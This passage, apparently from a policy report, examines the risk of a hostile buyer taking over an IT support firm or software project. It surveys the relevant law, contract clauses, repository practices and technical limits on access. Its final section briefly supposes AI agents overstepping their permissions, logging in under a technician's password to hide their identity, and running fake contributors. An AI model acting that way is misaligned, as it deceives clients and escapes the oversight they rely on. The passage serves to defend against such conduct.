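If the buyer ignored the rule, the practices might never know. Their vendor would still be an American company, and the rule doesn't automatically treat an American company as a restricted party because its owner is foreign. An American buyer would normally be outside the rule, even if an AI agent made all the decisions. The Justice Department could help by telling vendors' customers when it finds that a sale broke the rule.

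#### European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology vendors that includes each vendor's ultimate parent company. For important services, the contract must let the firm inspect and audit the vendor, and the vendor must report developments that could seriously affect the service. A bank that used the support firm would have a place to record the new parent company, but it wouldn't have to record the human who ultimately owns or controls that company. Supervisors could require firms to add this beneficial owner and to update the register within days of a sale.

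NIS2 covers more sectors, including medium-sized and larger managed service providers. Organisations it covers must consider their direct suppliers' security practices but have no general duty to find out who owns those suppliers. EU countries were supposed to pass laws implementing it by October 2024. According to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026), Ireland's cabinet approved publication of its bill only in 2026.

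#### The UK Bill

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) comes closest to describing the support firm. Its original text defines a managed service as ongoing management of a customer's IT by someone who connects to the customer's systems. This definition fits the risk much better than the planned investment-screening rule, which depends on whether a firm resells cloud services.

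The Bill then exempts micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. Staff at linked companies count towards the total, so the support firm might come under the Bill if a large group bought it. The newly formed company in the example has no other business, so the firm would remain exempt if that company bought it.

A covered provider must give the Information Commission, the regulator, its directors' names and report any change within seven days. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, gets a copy of the register every year. If a buyer kept the founder on as sole director, the provider would have no change to report. Parliament could fix this by adding beneficial owners to the register and requiring providers to tell their customers, as well as the regulator, about changes.

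UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes relevant proposals from members of the House of Lords. Baroness Kidron's amendment would let the regulator cover a small provider that poses a risk out of proportion to its size, and the support firm would be a reasonable candidate. Lord Clement-Jones's would exclude services without privileged access, including help desks that don't actively administer the customer's systems. That would spare many harmless firms from regulation, but Parliament would need to make clear that resetting passwords counts as administration, given what apparently happened at Marks and Spencer.

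The government proposed amendments that would let it order important organisations to stop using a vendor on national security grounds. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes the amendments as aimed at supply-chain threats. They would also allow a scheme requiring organisations to refer certain vendor deals to ministers. Ministers could use the scheme for changes of ownership by requiring a referral before an organisation renews a contract with a recently sold vendor. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Westminster Brief, 2026) reports that MPs also debated a clause that would have required a review of how many regulated bodies foreign states own.

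The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Passing it won't change much immediately, because the detailed security duties will come in later regulations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Compliance Hub (2026) expects most of them to take effect around 2028.

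### When the vendor changes hands

Until the law does more, customers can protect themselves with a change-of-control clause, which gives them certain rights when someone else gains the power to direct the vendor. Many contracts have only an assignment clause, which bars the vendor from transferring the contract to another company. A sale of the vendor's shares usually doesn't breach that clause, because the same company still holds the contract. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that even a merger had not breached such a clause, because the company that held the contract survived the merger.

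The clause should therefore cover any sale that changes who controls the vendor, directly or through a parent company. It should also cover a sale of the client contracts and passwords alone, and a decision to let an AI agent run the business. Clients of the remote-support firm could then respond in four steps.

#### Notice

The firm would notify each client of the sale 30 days before it closes, including which human will own the firm, who will be able to log in, and whether an AI agent will have any control over that access. Sellers may object, because they often keep a sale quiet so that staff and clients don't leave. A promise of confidentiality would partly address this, and the firm could wait until the buyer has signed before notifying clients.

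Clients also need a way to tell that a notice is real, because an impostor would send the same kind of email announcing new owners and new login details. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Clients should confirm the sale by calling a technician they already know.

#### Consent

Each client should have the right to decide whether the firm keeps its access under the new owner. The founder can then retire, and a client who dislikes the buyer can leave without a penalty. Giving every client a veto over the sale wouldn't work, because if each of the 200 clients had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be about 98%.

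#### Suspended credentials

On the day the sale closes, the client would end the firm's standing access by disabling the technicians' accounts, canceling access tokens and blocking the management program. A client without IT staff can do this only if it has its own administrator account, so it should ask for one when it first signs with the firm and keep the password somewhere the firm can't reach.

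Switching everything off could leave an office without patches or help for weeks. A practical compromise is to let technicians work during that time only in sessions the client opens and can watch. The client should also confirm the suspension in writing, since federal prosecutors probably wouldn't treat the firm's next login as a crime based on the clause alone.

#### Fresh approval

The client would then vet the firm as if it were new. It could meet the owner, ask where the money came from, and restore only the access the technicians have needed in recent months. Technicians who stayed on can be the best source of information, so the client might ask them whether the new owner has requested anything unusual, such as copies of every backup.

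A hostile owner can withhold the notice, so the clause should also require the firm to certify its ownership every year, because a signed false statement is much easier to prosecute than silence. In Britain, clients can also sign up for alerts from the company register. In the United States, they would mostly depend on the certificate, on the technicians and on noticing that a different person signs the invoices.

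If the fresh approval takes each client two hours, the clients spend 400 hours in total on the sale. That staff time costs little compared with a ransom demand, but because most sales are honest, clients may soon treat the process as a formality. Clients who can't spare the time should start with the suspension, because it protects them even if they learn nothing about the buyer.

### Software repositories

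Users of free software rarely have a contract, so the repository that distributes it would have to provide these protections. Repositories generally let an owner hand over a project without telling its users.

WordPress.org had no general review of sales, but it had stricter rules for a few plugins. From 2022, owners of plugins that WordPress.org featured had to ask its staff before anyone else could take over or publish changes (*Featured beta plugins now limit changes*, 2022). WordPress.org relaxed this in March 2026. *Featured plugins can't change committers* (dd32) describes a system in which owners can add people themselves and staff get a copy for review. Essential Plugin's buyer used the new account openly, so sending staff the same copy for every plugin might have drawn attention to it.

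WordPress users have asked before for public notices when a plugin changes owners. In WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?*, Mika Epstein, who represented the plugin review team, said the team could publish the changes it tracked but couldn't always know when a plugin had been sold. A buyer may take over the seller's account and password, or buy the whole company. WordPress.org could make sellers report sales and close the plugins of buyers who hide them, but it would still miss some sales, so every release still needs its automated review.

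npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, lets a maintainer add a new one and then leave. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular package, gave it to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added code designed to steal cryptocurrency. According to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*, npm now requires a second login code from maintainers of high-impact packages, scans for malicious code and supports proof of how a package was built. PyPI, its Python equivalent, has taken similar steps. The login checks wouldn't have stopped the event-stream volunteer, who was a legitimate maintainer.

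PyPI's administrators review requests to take over abandoned projects, but an active owner can transfer a project without review. In 2025 PyPI also began checking for expired internet domains. If a maintainer's email address uses a lapsed domain, anyone can buy the domain for a few dollars, receive the maintainer's email and reset the password. PyPI now stops trusting such addresses, which blocks this kind of takeover but doesn't prevent a sale that the maintainer agrees to.

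Browser extensions can often read every page a user visits, so a change of owner can expose passwords and email. In February 2021, Google removed The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users that its developer had sold to an unknown buyer the year before. Chrome asks users for approval when an update needs significant new permissions, so a buyer who picks an extension that already has broad permissions never triggers the request. Chrome could also switch an extension off when its owner changes, until the user accepts the new owner. Many users would click "accept" without reading, but companies that manage their employees' browsers could keep the extension off until someone had checked the buyer.

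### Limits that work whoever owns the vendor

Some protections work even if no one knows about the sale. They matter most for small offices, which have little chance of identifying the real buyer behind a nominee.

Least privilege is hard to apply to a firm that needs administrator rights, because an administrator can undo many restrictions and delete the logs. The client has to put some things out of the firm's reach. It could send logs to an outside service where the firm can't alter them, keep a second set of backups with a different vendor, and encrypt the first set with a key that only the client holds. Someone who bought the firm would then need to control the second vendor too to destroy both sets of backups. The client could lose data if it lost the key, so it should keep a copy of the key in a bank or with its lawyer.

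Credentials can also expire. If a technician works on a client's computers for two hours a week, a permanent password is valid for all 168. A credential issued for each session would be valid about 1% of the time. A hostile owner can still ask for one, but someone at the client has to approve the request, which leaves a record. This check fails if that person routinely approves requests without looking. Microsoft has moved its resellers in this direction by replacing delegated administrator rights with narrower ones that expire after at most two years. A two-year permission could easily still be valid after the vendor is sold, so clients should choose a shorter one.

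Staged updates limit how many customers a bad release can reach. A publisher or repository sends a release to 1% of users, such as 1,800 of 180,000 installations, then waits and continues if nothing goes wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because it went to nearly everyone at once. The damage from that accident was visible within minutes, but Essential Plugin's backdoor lay dormant for eight months, so staging would have done little against it.

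Waiting also leaves the customer exposed when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. A customer could install urgent security fixes immediately and hold other releases for a week, but a hostile publisher would then label every release urgent, so the repository or another independent reviewer should decide what counts as urgent.

Code review by people the project already knows can catch a backdoor before anyone installs it. A repository could require two approvals for each release of widely used software, at least one of them from someone who worked on the project before it changed owners. A seller could agree to stay on as that reviewer for six months. Essential Plugin's buyer added the backdoor about three months after opening a new account, so a competent reviewer could have seen it. A patient buyer would wait until the seller had left, and small projects may have nobody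 else to review releases. For them, the repository's own automated review is probably the best substitute.

### Identifying agents and the people behind them

A client might also want to know whether it is dealing with an AI agent and who is responsible for it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems people already use to log in to websites. A user would log in as usual, the agent would have its own identity, and a digital token would record what the user had allowed the agent to do. The website could check all of this before letting the agent in, and the user could cancel the token later.

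If the support firm used such a scheme, a client could allow an agent to install patches but refuse it access to patient records. The logs would distinguish the agent's actions from a technician's. The scheme would help most with an agent that oversteps during a legitimate task, because its token wouldn't contain the permission it needed.

The scheme helps less against deception. A token can prove that a particular account gave an agent permission, but the account may belong to a nominee who approves whatever the agent requests. An agent could also log in with a technician's password instead of a token, and the client would see only the technician. Blycha and colleagues' proposed register and the certificates for Arbel and colleagues' A-corps have the same weakness.

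Other researchers have proposed "personhood credentials" that would let people prove online that they are human without revealing their names. These would make it harder for one agent to run twenty fake contributors to a software project, since each would need a different human's credential. But they wouldn't show who makes the decisions, and some people would probably lend their credentials, as helpers in the North Korean schemes lent their identities.

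A client can get part of the benefit without waiting for a standard. Its contract could require the vendor to disclose every agent that can access the client's systems, give each one a separate account, and name a human who can switch it off. The client could then block agent accounts from its most sensitive systems and require a technician to make the riskiest changes, such as replacing the administrator passwords, in person at its office. A visit from a technician the client already knows is a stronger check than a digital signature, though this may no longer hold if the new owner replaces the technician.
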